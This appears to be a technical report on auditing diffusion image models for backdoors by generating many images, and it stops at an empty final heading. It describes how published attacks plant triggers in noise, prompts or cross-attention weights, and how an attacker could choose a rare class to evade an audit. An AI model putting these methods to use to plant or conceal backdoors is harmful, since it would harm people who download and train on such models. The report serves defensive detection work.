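# Detecting backdoors in diffusion models by auditing their generated images

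## How diffusion models generate images and how backdoors work in them

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise a little at a time. A well-known example is Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run. Developers publish trained models on sites such as Hugging Face, and other people alter those models and upload their own versions. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, point out that this open sharing makes it easy to spread a manipulated model.

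A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. The model then produces what the attacker chose, the target. Without the trigger, its images look like those of a model with no backdoor. In an output audit, auditors look for the backdoor by generating many images and searching them for something that does not belong. This can succeed only if the model sometimes produces the target when nobody has asked for it.

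### From noise to image

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, described the version on which much later work builds, known as DDPM. Training starts from real images. Take an image $x_0$, an array of numbers between −1 and 1, and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, meaning one independent draw per number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

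$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step number $t$ runs from 1 to $T$ (1,000 in their experiments), while $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The image is slightly noisy at small $t$. By $t = T$ almost nothing of it remains, and the array follows the standard normal distribution $N(0, I)$. The network receives the noisy array and the step number, and is trained to estimate the noise $\epsilon$ by minimizing the squared error.

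Generation reverses this process. A program draws the initial noise, an array $x_T$, from $N(0, I)$. The network estimates the noise in the array, and the program subtracts part of that estimate and feeds the slightly cleaner array back into the network. After $T$ rounds, the array is an image.

DDPM also adds a small dose of fresh noise after every round except the last. Two runs from the same initial noise can therefore end in different pictures, unless a seed fixes the later draws as well. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network also works without the fresh noise. Their sampler, DDIM, first uses the network's noise estimate $\epsilon_\theta$ to guess the finished image, and then mixes that guess with the estimated noise at the next lower level:

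$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

These formulas have no random terms, so the initial noise determines the whole image. An auditor can therefore save the noise behind a suspicious image and regenerate the image later. DDIM can also skip most of the steps. Song and colleagues estimated that generating 50,000 images with DDPM would take about 20 hours at 32 × 32 pixels and nearly 1,000 hours at 256 × 256 on one graphics card of the time. DDIM produced high-quality images 10 to 50 times faster, which can make an audit of a very large number of images feasible.

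### Labels and prompts

A model trained only on images draws whatever the noise leads to. To steer it, developers give the network a condition $c$, such as a class label or a text prompt, as an extra input at every round. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, strengthened the effect by randomly blanking the condition during training, so that one network learns to denoise both with it and without it. When generating, the sampler computes both noise estimates and exaggerates the difference:

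$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

A larger weight $w$ holds the image closer to the request and costs variety.

Text-to-image models also have a text encoder, which converts the prompt into lists of numbers. The denoising network takes these in through cross-attention layers, a design that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced and Stable Diffusion adopted. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end. A downloaded text-to-image model therefore contains several networks, and a backdoor may be in only one of them.

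### A second destination for the noise

The idea of hiding a backdoor in the denoising process itself goes back to BadDiffusion, an attack that Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, built by changing what happens to some of the training examples. Ordinary examples dissolve into plain noise as above. For a poisoned example, $x'_0$ is the target image and the mixture has an extra term:

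$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x'_0 + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $r$ is a clean training picture with the trigger pattern $g$ stamped on it. As $\bar\alpha_t$ goes to 0, the target fades out and $r$ fades in, so the poisoned example ends as noise with a faint picture underneath, distributed approximately as $N(r, I)$ instead of $N(0, I)$.

The network has to learn to denoise from both starting points. From noise centred on zero, it has to produce ordinary images. From noise with the trigger added, it has to remove some of the trigger along with the noise in each round and bring the array closer to the target. A single pixel isn't enough to tell which case applies, because the noise is at least as strong as the trigger, but the difference is clear over hundreds of pixels together, and the network can learn to use it. After training, the attacker starts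 the sampler from $N(g, I)$ and gets the target, while everyone else starts from clean noise, drawn from $N(0, I)$, and gets ordinary images.

Chou and colleagues demonstrated the attack on CelebA-HQ, a collection of face photographs, with a pair of eyeglasses as the trigger and a picture of a cat as the target. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, a poison rate (the share of training examples altered to plant the backdoor) of 5% was enough for most combinations of trigger and target. The faces needed 20%. They assumed that a user would check a downloaded model by its FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is better when lower. Their backdoored models pass that check. Even at a 50% poison rate, the face model's FID was about 10% better than that of the original model. Because FID summarises a whole set of images,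 one cat among ten thousand faces would hardly change it.

In a later attack, *TrojDiff*, Chen, Song and Li allowed the trigger noise to be narrower as well as shifted. They drew it from $N(\mu, \gamma^2 I)$ with $\mu = (1-\gamma)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the trigger picture and $\gamma$ is the share of noise in the blend. They blended a Hello Kitty image into the noise with $\gamma = 0.6$, and in other runs they put a white square in one corner. TrojDiff works with both DDPM and DDIM, though the attacker activates it with a modified sampler. Its target can be a whole class of images as well as a single picture.

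*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) generalizes the construction so that the weights on target, trigger and noise can follow any schedule, with BadDiffusion as a special case. It works with many standard samplers without modifying them, and it extends to latent diffusion and to triggers in captions. Chou, Chen and Ho also found that their earlier attack, BadDiffusion, is much less effective with deterministic samplers such as DDIM. DDIM's speed makes large audits practical, but some backdoors may not appear in the images it generates.

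Backdoor attacks on diffusion models began with these methods, but newer attacks don't always poison training data. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes EvilEdit, a later method that directly rewrites a small number of cross-attention parameters. It uses no training data, so a poison rate doesn't apply to this kind of backdoor.

### Activation through the noise, the prompt, or chance

To use a trigger in the noise, an attacker must control the noise. Triggered noise is also fairly easy to spot, and *DisDet* (2024) measured a clear difference between the triggered noise of earlier attacks and true Gaussian noise. This helps a service that can inspect the noise its users submit, but not an auditor, who receives no triggered noise.

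Prompt triggers are easier to deliver. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) altered only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. Replacing a Latin "o" in the prompt with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter made the model generate a different picture from the one requested, and emojis or whole words also worked as triggers. The denoising network was unchanged, so an audit that gives it random noise and no text would not use any of the altered weights. Victims may well enter the trigger unknowingly, since people copy prompts from strangers and use prompt-rewriting tools that can insert unusual characters, as *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) notes. Some attackers deliberately choose ordinary language. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) proposes "teddy bear" as a trigger because it attracts less suspicion than a rare string,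 although an auditor's own list of prompts might also contain it.

An audit that supplies no trigger can see the backdoor's target only if the model generates it by chance. This may be possible because backdoor training gives the model a way to produce the target, whereas a clean model gives it a negligible probability. *TooBad* (2026) describes the target as lying inside the backdoored model's sample space. How often ordinary noise leads to the target is still an open question.

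A backdoor that responded only to its exact trigger would, in practice, never fire by chance. For a rough calculation, take a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 numbers. Suppose that the trigger shifts 300 of them by 1, and that the model produces the target whenever the initial noise is closer to the trigger pattern than to zero. Clean noise meets this condition with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Any chance firing frequent enough to observe must therefore come from imprecise learning, where the network also produces the target from noise or prompts that only resemble the trigger, or do not resemble it at all.

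A backdoor can also affect images when no trigger is supplied. When Chou and colleagues planted caption triggers in Stable Diffusion, some triggers barely changed the encoded caption, and the model then produced the target about as often for clean captions as for triggered ones. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023), Pan, Yao and colleagues stamped a small pattern on some training images, gave those images the wrong label and trained the model as usual. In one setup, the pattern appeared in 73.4% of the images generated from the prompt for that label, without any trigger at generation, while FID on the other prompts stayed close to normal.

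That last case is a borderline backdoor, because an everyday prompt triggers it. *Nightshade* (2023) falls outside the term, since it poisons training data so that common prompts give wrong images for everybody, with no dormant behaviour in the model. Most backdoor attackers want the model to behave normally on ordinary prompts. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a general training objective for these attacks, in which one term penalises every departure from the clean model on ordinary inputs, but the backdoor can still fire on them by chance.

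### What the target looks like

Lin and colleagues sort backdoor targets into fixed images, patches, added objects, replaced objects and styles. TrojDiff's target classes also belong on this list. The type of target matters for auditing because each type leaves a different kind of trace among thousands of generated images.

| Target | Published example | Trace in the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed image | A cat from a model of faces (Chou and colleagues) | Near-duplicates: almost identical images from different noise |
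| A class foreign to the training data | Handwritten 8s from a model of photographs (Chen and colleagues) | Images that differ from one another but are all out of place |
| A class within the training data | Horses from a CIFAR-10 model (Chen and colleagues) | Normal-looking images, too many of one kind |
| A patch | A small stamped pattern (Pan and colleagues) | The same mark on otherwise unrelated images |
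| An added or replaced object | A cat where the prompt asked for a dog (Lin and colleagues) | A plausible picture that does not match its prompt |
| A style | Picasso's manner (Lin and colleagues) | The right content with a look nobody requested |

A fixed image is the easiest of these targets to recognise. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the triggered outputs differed from the target picture by a mean squared error of the order of 10⁻⁴, which is too small to see, so two accidental firings would produce practically the same picture. Horses are the hardest to recognise. A clean CIFAR-10 model without labels should draw a horse about one time in ten anyway, so a single horse is not evidence of a backdoor. Only an unusually high number of horses, or a horse generated when the request was for a truck, could be evidence.

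### The auditor's position

The auditor has downloaded the weights and can run the model without limit, choosing the noise, seeds, sampler and prompts. Access to the weights (white-box access) also allows trigger inversion, which computes an input pattern that behaves like the hidden trigger. The auditor has no clean copy of the same model, and so cannot run both from the same noise and compare the results. The auditor also doesn't know the trigger, the target, or whether there is a backdoor at all. In Chou and colleagues' threat model, the user has some of the clean training data, but someone who takes a model from a stranger may have none.

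What an output audit can achieve in this position depends largely on one number, the firing rate $p$. It is the share of ordinarily generated images in which the backdoor's target appears:

$$p = \Pr[\text{the target appears in the image}], \qquad x_T \sim N(0, I)$$

with prompts or labels drawn from whatever list the auditor uses. The success rates in attack papers are a different quantity. When Chen and colleagues report success above 98% for targets from a foreign class, they are counting images generated with the trigger present, and a model can score 98% there with a $p$ of practically zero. For a target that clean models also draw, such as the horses, only the excess over the normal share counts as a sign of the backdoor.

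The firing rate $p$ also depends on which images the auditor requests, as well as on the weights. Suppose a backdoor acts on one victim class out of ten and fires on 1% of the images in that class. Then $p$ is 0.1% if the auditor spreads requests evenly over the ten classes, and zero if the auditor requests only the other nine. The sampler may also change $p$, since BadDiffusion behaves differently under random and deterministic sampling.

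## How often a backdoor fires when nobody supplies the trigger

The firing rate $p$ has an exact formula in one idealised case, where the network has learned its training data perfectly, including the backdoor, and the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, as DDPM does. In this case, $p$ depends only on the strength of the trigger and the share of training examples that carried it. The formula and figures below are original calculations, not measurements. Few measurements have been published, and the most detailed set shows much higher rates than the formula gives.

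### The rate for a perfectly trained network

A given noisy array could have come from many training images. The network with the lowest possible training loss returns the average of these images, each weighted by its probability given the array. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) calls this average the "optimal denoiser". *RayFlow* (2025) extends the derivation of this average to cases where each training image turns into noise with its own centre, as BadDiffusion's poisoned examples do.

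In a clean model, the initial noise carries no information about the finished image. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) derives that, at full noise, the probability of each image is its share of the training data. The fresh noise added in later rounds determines the image. In a backdoored model, poisoned examples end as noise centred on the trigger $g$ and ordinary ones as noise centred on zero, so the initial noise is evidence about which group it belongs to.

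Let $\pi$ be the poison rate and $s$ the length of the trigger vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an array $x$ came from a poisoned example are

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{target}\mid x]}{\Pr[\text{ordinary image}\mid x]} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\exp\!\left(g\cdot x-\frac{s^2}{2}\right)$$

The exponential is the ratio of the two bell curves at $x$. For clean noise, $g\cdot x$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, so it equals $s z$ with $z$ standard normal. The function $\mathrm{sigmoid}(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns log-odds into a probability. With random sampling, the perfect model produces the target from each starting array with exactly this probability, and the average over clean noise is the firing rate:

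$$p=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(s z-\frac{s^2}{2}-\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\right)\right]$$

The formula assumes that the sampler takes many small steps, that no trace of the image survives at full noise, and that all poisoned examples share the centre $g$. BadDiffusion breaks the last assumption because it places its trigger over a clean photograph, so the centre varies between examples. The photograph usually moves the poisoned noise further from zero, which lowers $p$. In a model with class labels, $\pi$ is the share of poisoned examples within the requested class.

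Numerical integration gives these rates for two poison rates:

| Trigger length $s$ | Target from clean noise, $\pi$ = 10% | Target from triggered noise, $\pi$ = 10% | Target from clean noise, $\pi$ = 0.5% | Target from triggered noise, $\pi$ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9% | 47% | 0.45% | 11% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 91% | 0.13% | 73% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 99.4% | 0.011% | 98% |
| 8 | 0.0016% | 99.99% | 0.0003% | 99.9% |
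| 10 | 0.000015% | over 99.99% | 0.000003% | over 99.99% |

At a 10% poison rate, an auditor would see the target about once in 100 images at $s=4$, once in 1,500 at $s=6$, once in 63,000 at $s=8$ and once in 7 million at $s=10$. The rate falls so fast because clean noise has to resemble the trigger by chance. At $s=6$, the target has even odds only when $z$ exceeds about 3.4, which happens in roughly 4 of 10,000 draws.

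The columns for clean and triggered noise are tied together. Over the whole training mixture, the perfect model must produce the target exactly as often as it occurred in training. If $a$ is the success rate with the trigger present, then

$$(1-\pi)\,p+\pi a=\pi,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{\pi(1-a)}{1-\pi}$$

The more reliably the trigger works, the less often the backdoor fires without it. The firing rate also can't exceed the poison rate. *TooBad* reports success above 85% at a poison rate of 0.5%. If that model reproduced its training mixture, its firing rate would be at most about 0.08%.

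A trigger that shifts $n$ numbers by $h$ each has length $s=h\sqrt n$. Shifting 36 numbers by 1 gives $s=6$, and the earlier example of 300 numbers shifted by 1 gives $s\approx17$, far beyond the end of the table. Faint triggers are shorter. A shift of 0.1 in all 3,072 numbers of a 32 × 32 colour image gives $s\approx5.5$. *TooBad* limits both the size of each shift and how many numbers it alters, to make the triggered noise look Gaussian. These limits also cap $s$, so a trigger that is hard to spot in the noise may fire by chance more often than a conspicuous one.

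Most experiments on noise triggers have not measured how often the backdoor fires without the trigger. Chou and colleagues used FID to evaluate 10,000 trigger-free images from each CIFAR-10 model. At a firing rate of 0.07%, about seven of those images would be targets, and FID would barely change.

### Rates measured with TEMPO-Diffusion

Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, counted how often their backdoored models produced the target from clean noise. They built the attack to fire this way because they reasoned that an attacker can't reach the noise on a victim's computer, so a backdoor that needs triggered noise has little practical use. In their scenario, someone downloads the model to generate extra training images for a classifier. Some of those images carry a planted mark, and the classifier learns from them.

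Three of the same researchers had tried a similar idea in 2024 with DevilDiffusion, an attack on class-conditional models. It relies on the event that the formula describes, a rare draw of ordinary noise that happens to contain the trigger pattern. The model then produces one fixed target image. Aiken and colleagues give no firing rate in their summary of the earlier work.

TEMPO-Diffusion acts on one victim class. During training, all classes appear with the trigger, but only the victim class appears with the malicious target, so the model learns to ignore the trigger for other classes. The trigger is also present only within a chosen range of noise levels. The target is an 8 × 8 magenta square on an otherwise normal picture, so a program can easily count the images that contain it.

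The experiments used CIFAR-10 and two traffic-sign datasets. GTSRB has German signs in 43 classes of very unequal size, while CALISA, which Aiken and colleagues assembled, has Canadian and US signs in 40 classes of equal size. The experiments covered three backdoor arrangements. In "one-to-one", a request for the victim class sometimes yields an image of another class with the square on it. "Same-class" yields the requested class with the square, and "all-to-one" yields any class with the square. The table gives the share of victim-class images that contained the target, for a 4 × 4 trigger.

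| Dataset | Arrangement | DDPM, clean noise | DDPM, triggered noise | DDIM, clean noise | DDIM, triggered noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-to-one | 28.5% | 29.7% | 18.0% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same-class | 8.8% | 14.3% | 10.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-one | 15.0% | 20.3% | 11.7% | 98.4% |
| GTSRB | One-to-one | 22.3% | 23.6% | 21.9% | 29.7% |
| GTSRB | Same-class | 11.5% | 14.1% | 10.9% | 72.7% |
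| GTSRB | All-to-one | 6.2% | 36.5% | 7.8% | 81.2% |
| CALISA | One-to-one | 2.7% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 50.8% |
| CALISA | Same-class | 11.7% | 17.4% | 13.3% | 71.9% |
| CALISA | All-to-one | 18.4% | 23.0% | 14.8% | 75.8% |

An auditor who requested the victim class would easily find the square even at the lowest of these rates. Images of other classes generated from clean noise almost never contained it. Four faster samplers gave similar victim-class rates on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, between 3% and 20%.

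Adding the trigger to the initial noise usually made a large difference with DDIM but little difference in most rows with DDPM. This is likely because these models learned the trigger only at intermediate noise levels, and DDPM's fresh noise hides a pattern in the initial noise before sampling reaches those levels. DDIM adds no fresh noise. When the initial noise is clean, neither sampler is consistently better at exposing the backdoor.

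The DDIM rates probably come from samples of 128 images, since each is a multiple of 1/128 after rounding. If so, the 3.9% for CALISA corresponds to five images, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The models in this table also filled in a masked region of an existing picture (in-painting) instead of generating a whole image, so an audit that starts from pure noise might find different rates.

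FID would not have exposed these models. With DDPM, it changed by between −1.79 and +0.22 compared with a clean model, improving slightly in most cases. With DDIM, the largest increase was 3.16, on CIFAR-10. Aiken and colleagues call the effect negligible in all cases, but that understates it for GTSRB with the four faster samplers, where FID rose by between 4.6 and 6.3. An auditor would still need a clean model for comparison to notice the rise.

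### Why real networks can fire more often than the ideal

On GTSRB, a 4 × 4 trigger gave a clean-noise rate of about 15%, against about 1% for an 8 × 8 trigger. The formula also predicts a higher rate for the smaller trigger, but its rates are far lower under ideal conditions. If each trigger shifted all three colour channels by 1, the lengths would be about 7 and 14. At a 10% poison rate, the formula would then give roughly 0.01% for the small trigger and one in a trillion for the large one. Aiken and colleagues report the trigger's size in pixels, not its strength, so this isn't a proper test of the formula. Weaker triggers or a high poison rate within the victim class would account for part of the gap.

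Some of the untriggered firings may come from how the attack uses its time window. At noise levels below the window, the model trains on the malicious picture with no trigger present. At those levels the picture is ordinary training data for the victim class, so some requests for the class should yield it. In the experiments, the backdoor fired much more often when the window was at the beginning or middle of generation than when it was at the end, with both clean and triggered noise.

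Imperfect learning can also raise the firing rate. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) models a network trained for a limited number of steps, whose estimate at each input is an average over a surrounding region of inputs. If a region contains both triggered and clean noise, averaging gives the clean noise some of the target's probability. A network that picked up only a quarter of the shifted numbers would behave as if $s$ were half as large. For a trigger of length 8 and a 10% poison rate, this would raise the firing rate from 0.0016% to 1%, but it would also lower the attacker's success rate with the trigger from 99.99% to 91%.

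Real diffusion models depart from the ideal. As *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) points out, an ideal denoiser for a finite training set can only reproduce its training images. Real models generate new ones because built-in biases and constraints keep them from learning that ideal. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) compared several trained networks with the ideal denoiser and found that they deviated from it in the same way. Leakage from a backdoor could therefore be systematic and recur when someone retrains the model. But neither result is about backdoors, and a given network could also fire less often than the ideal if it misses the rare clean noise that resembles the trigger.

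Chou and colleagues found a possible sign of leakage at very high poison rates. With a plain grey box as the trigger, their models tended to overfit to the target, and FID became much worse at poison rates of 70% and 90%. A stop-sign trigger caused less damage. The worse FID could mean that clean noise was regularly producing the target, or that image quality had declined in general.

### One victim class among many

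If the auditor requests class $c$ with frequency $w_c$, and the target appears in a share $p_c$ of its images, the firing rate for the whole audit is

$$p=\sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

In the CALISA one-to-one model, the backdoor fires on 2.7% of images in one class. If all 40 classes are requested equally often, that is about 0.07% of all images, or roughly one in 1,500. This happens to match the ideal rate for a trigger of length 6 at a 10% poison rate, though for a different reason. The same averaging lowers the rate from 28.5% to 2.9% for the CIFAR-10 one-to-one model and from 22.3% to 0.5% for the GTSRB one.

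Dilution affects the number of images an audit needs, but an auditor can partly undo it by recording results for each class separately. A target that appears in 27 of 1,000 images of a single sign is much easier to notice than one that appears in 27 of 40,000 mixed images. A text-to-image model has no fixed list of classes to separate. If the backdoor affects only one in a thousand of the auditor's prompts, even a 28.5% rate on that prompt becomes 0.03% overall.

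Even such a small share of marked images can do harm. Aiken and colleagues generated 1,000 images per class from their CALISA models and trained ResNet-50 classifiers on them. At the measured rate, the one-to-one DDPM set would have contained about 27 marked images out of 40,000. The classifier trained on that set still gave the attacker's chosen label to every marked test image used to measure success. The measured rate was slightly higher for DDIM images, but success was only 54%, so the number of marked images alone does not determine the damage.

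Across all three datasets, the success rate with DDPM images ranged from 28% for the same-class arrangement on GTSRB to 100% on CALISA. Accuracy on unmarked test images fell by less than five percentage points in every case, too little to alert most users.

However, the one-to-one attack did not work as intended. It was meant to make a classifier misread only the victim class when the magenta square is present, but the classifiers also misread marked images of other classes. Aiken and colleagues conclude that their method can make a classifier react to the mark in general, but can't yet restrict the error to one class. This failure does not protect someone who trains a classifier on the images, because the mark affects more inputs than the attacker planned. They also tested Elijah, a defence based on trigger inversion, with mixed results.

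### When the target is more common than in the training data

A backdoor's pattern may also appear in a larger share of the generated images than of the training images, which Pan and colleagues call trigger amplification. They use "trigger" to mean the pattern stamped on the mislabelled training images, which is the target in an output audit.

The clearest example is the 73.4% rate on one prompt, which asked for a garbage truck. The model was Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, with 10% of the pictures poisoned. Of the 1,000 generated images, 54% had the pattern but did not show a garbage truck. Another 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the pattern, although no real photograph of a garbage truck in the training set had it. A separately trained classifier sorted the images, and it wrongly detected the pattern in only 0.2% of images from a normally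 trained model.

The 73.4% should be compared with the share of training pictures under the garbage-truck label that carry the pattern, because all the poisoned pictures had that label. If the ten classes are about equal in size, genuine garbage trucks make up 10% of the data and poisoned pictures another 10%, so about half of the pictures with the label carry the pattern. The amplification is then roughly one and a half times, whereas a comparison with the 10% poison rate would exaggerate it to seven. Pan and colleagues also compare within the label, and at every poison rate they tried, they found the pattern more often in the generated images than in the training pictures with the same label.

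The noise contains no trigger here, so $s=0$ in the formula and the ideal firing rate equals the poison rate within the class, about 50%. The remaining 23 percentage points need another cause, and classifier-free guidance is a good candidate. Pan and colleagues used a guidance weight of 5 and found that higher weights increased the amplification, especially at a 10% poison rate. Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes the requested label from images in general, and this pattern occurs only under that label.

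The poison rate also changes what an auditor would see. At 1%, most of the excess images matched their prompts but had the pattern added. From about 5% upwards, images that did not match their prompts became common too. At the lowest rate, checking each image against its prompt would therefore miss most of the affected images, though searching for a repeated mark could find them. In every setting that Pan and colleagues tested, two existing detectors for poisoned images separated patterned from clean images better in the generated sets than in the original training sets.

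## Choosing what to feed the model and how many images to generate

An auditor can easily calculate how many images to generate after choosing the lowest firing rate worth detecting. Deciding what to request is harder, especially for text-to-image models, where the firing rate depends on the auditor's prompts.

### How many images it takes to see the target

Suppose the backdoor fires on a share $p$ of images, and the auditor draws fresh noise and a fresh label or prompt every time. Each image then lacks the target with probability $1-p$, independently of the others. All $n$ images lack it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

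$$\Pr[\text{at least one hit}]=1-(1-p)^n$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$, rounded up, gives

$$n=\left\lceil\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\right\rceil\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same calculation to rare harmful outputs and gets the sample sizes in the second column below. The other two columns are new calculations for this report.

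| Firing rate $p$ | One hit, 95% chance | One hit, 99% chance | Two hits, 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 | 474,385 |

These numbers assume that the auditor recognises every target; a search that finds only half of them needs twice as many images.

Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so choosing $n$ means choosing the lowest rate that the audit will reliably catch. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates what happens when the guess is wrong. A run of 299 images, sized for a rate of 1%, finds nothing 22% of the time if the true rate is 0.5%. A run of 598 images, sized for a rate of 0.5%, finds nothing only 0.25% of the time if the true rate is 1%.

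The last column of the table matters because one odd picture may be an accident, whereas two nearly identical pictures from different noise are hard to explain away. The chance of exactly one hit is $np(1-p)^{n-1}$, and subtracting it as well gives

$$\Pr[\text{at least two hits}]=1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

At a firing rate of 0.1%, asking for two hits raises the count from 2,995 to 4,742, an increase of 58%.

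That holds if any two hits match, as they do when the target is one fixed image. Aiken and colleagues also trained models with pools of 32, 128 or 512 target pictures. If a model reproduced 32 pictures equally often, the first few hits would probably all be different. At the same 0.1% rate, an auditor would need about 15,900 images for a 95% chance of a matching pair, or about 57,400 if the pool held 512 pictures. An auditor who searched for the magenta square that all the pictures share would still need only two hits.

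### What a run without hits rules out

The same formula gives an upper limit on the firing rate when nothing turns up. After $n$ images without a hit, the limit is the rate at which such a run would have had a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 images contain no hits, the rule of three puts the firing rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients.

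The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, the method would find nothing in fewer than one run in twenty. It isn't the probability that this model is clean, which also depends on how common backdoors are among such models.

An auditor can check the results as they arrive and extend a clean run without weakening the limit. The auditor would wrongly rule out the true rate only after a clean run of the length in the table, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however long the run continues.

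### Dividing the images among classes

If a model uses class labels, the auditor can pick a label at random for each image or generate a fixed number of images per class. Suppose a backdoor fires on 2.7% of images in one of 40 classes, like the weakest one in Aiken and colleagues' experiments, and the auditor doesn't know which class. With random labels, the backdoor fires on 2.7% ÷ 40, or 0.0675%, of all images, so the auditor needs 4,437 images for a 95% chance of getting at least one backdoored image. With a fixed number per class, the auditor needs 110 images from each class to have the same chance of catching a 2.7% rate, or 4,400 in all.

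It is no accident that the quota comes out slightly ahead. With $m$ images from each of $C$ classes, and $p$ the average of the class rates $p_c$, the chance of no hits satisfies

$$\prod_{c=1}^{C}(1-p_c)^m\le(1-p)^{Cm}$$

because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. So a quota never does worse than the same number of evenly random requests, though at low rates the gain is tiny.

A quota makes much more difference when the classes would otherwise be sampled unevenly. The GTSRB training set has 210 pictures of the 20 km/h sign and 2,250 of the 50 km/h sign. An auditor who requests classes in those proportions, and generates 110 images of the 50 km/h sign, generates only about ten of the 20 km/h sign. Ten images would expose a 2.7% backdoor only 24% of the time. An attacker who expected such an audit could reduce the chance of detection by choosing a rare class.

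The quota also gives a separate limit for each class. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that in drug safety the rule of three applies to subgroups of patients, such as age groups, and it applies to classes in the same way. If all 110 images from a class are clean, the rate in that class is below about 2.7% at 95% confidence. If all 4,400 images are clean, the 40 limits all hold at once at 95% confidence, since a higher rate in any one class would probably have produced a hit there. The average rate over the classes is then below about 0.07%.

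The distribution of hits over the classes can suggest whether they are related to the label. The 2.7% backdoor would produce about three hits, all in one class. Three hits unrelated to the label would land in the same class only once in 1,600 audits. If the hits do share a class, the auditor can generate more images of it.

These totals are reliable only if the assumed rate is right, and an attacker may settle for less than 2.7%. A 1% rate in the victim class raises the quota to 299 images per class and the total to 11,960. At 0.1%, the total is 119,800.

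### Prompts for text-to-image models

If a fraction $f$ of the auditor's prompts contain the trigger, and the backdoor succeeds on those prompts with probability $a$, the firing rate is roughly $p=fa$, ignoring any firing on prompts without the trigger.

In tests by Lin and colleagues, EvilEdit, the attack that rewrites cross-attention parameters, replaced a dog with a cat in 61.1% of triggered images, as judged by GPT-4o. At that success rate, if one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger phrase, the auditor would need about 49,000 images. If none of the prompts contains the phrase, $f$ is zero and generating more images will not expose the backdoor.

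The rule of three has the same limitation. Finding no hits in 3,000 images bounds the firing rate only for prompts like the ones used. Kaur argues more generally that a behaviour may occur only on inputs that almost never appear in the test but make up nearly all of real use. Test collections tend to be narrow. Kaur compared two collections of adversarial prompts for language models with real user queries and found that the adversarial prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries.

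The most useful prompts are therefore those the future user will enter. A company that wants a model for product pictures can sample from its own product descriptions, and the limit then applies to the company's use. It is also worthwhile to vary the form of the prompts. Lin and colleagues found the mislabelling attack by Pan and colleagues much weaker than they expected, with a success rate of 34.1%. They suspect the cause was their detailed captions, since the original experiments used short ones of the form "A photo of a" plus a class name. An audit that uses only long prompts might miss such a backdoor.

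Several images from one prompt are worth less than the same number from different prompts, because a prompt without the trigger is likely to fail every time. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Kaur applies to AI testing. If there are $m$ images per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same prompt, the effective sample size is approximately

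$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If an audit generates ten images from each of 300 prompts, and the correlation between images from the same prompt is $\rho=0.1$, the 3,000 images count as about 1,580 independent ones. If the trigger works nearly every time, $\rho$ is close to 1 and they count as little more than 300. When prompts are plentiful, it is best to spread a fixed number of images across as many prompts as possible, with one image per prompt.

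### Trying every possible trigger

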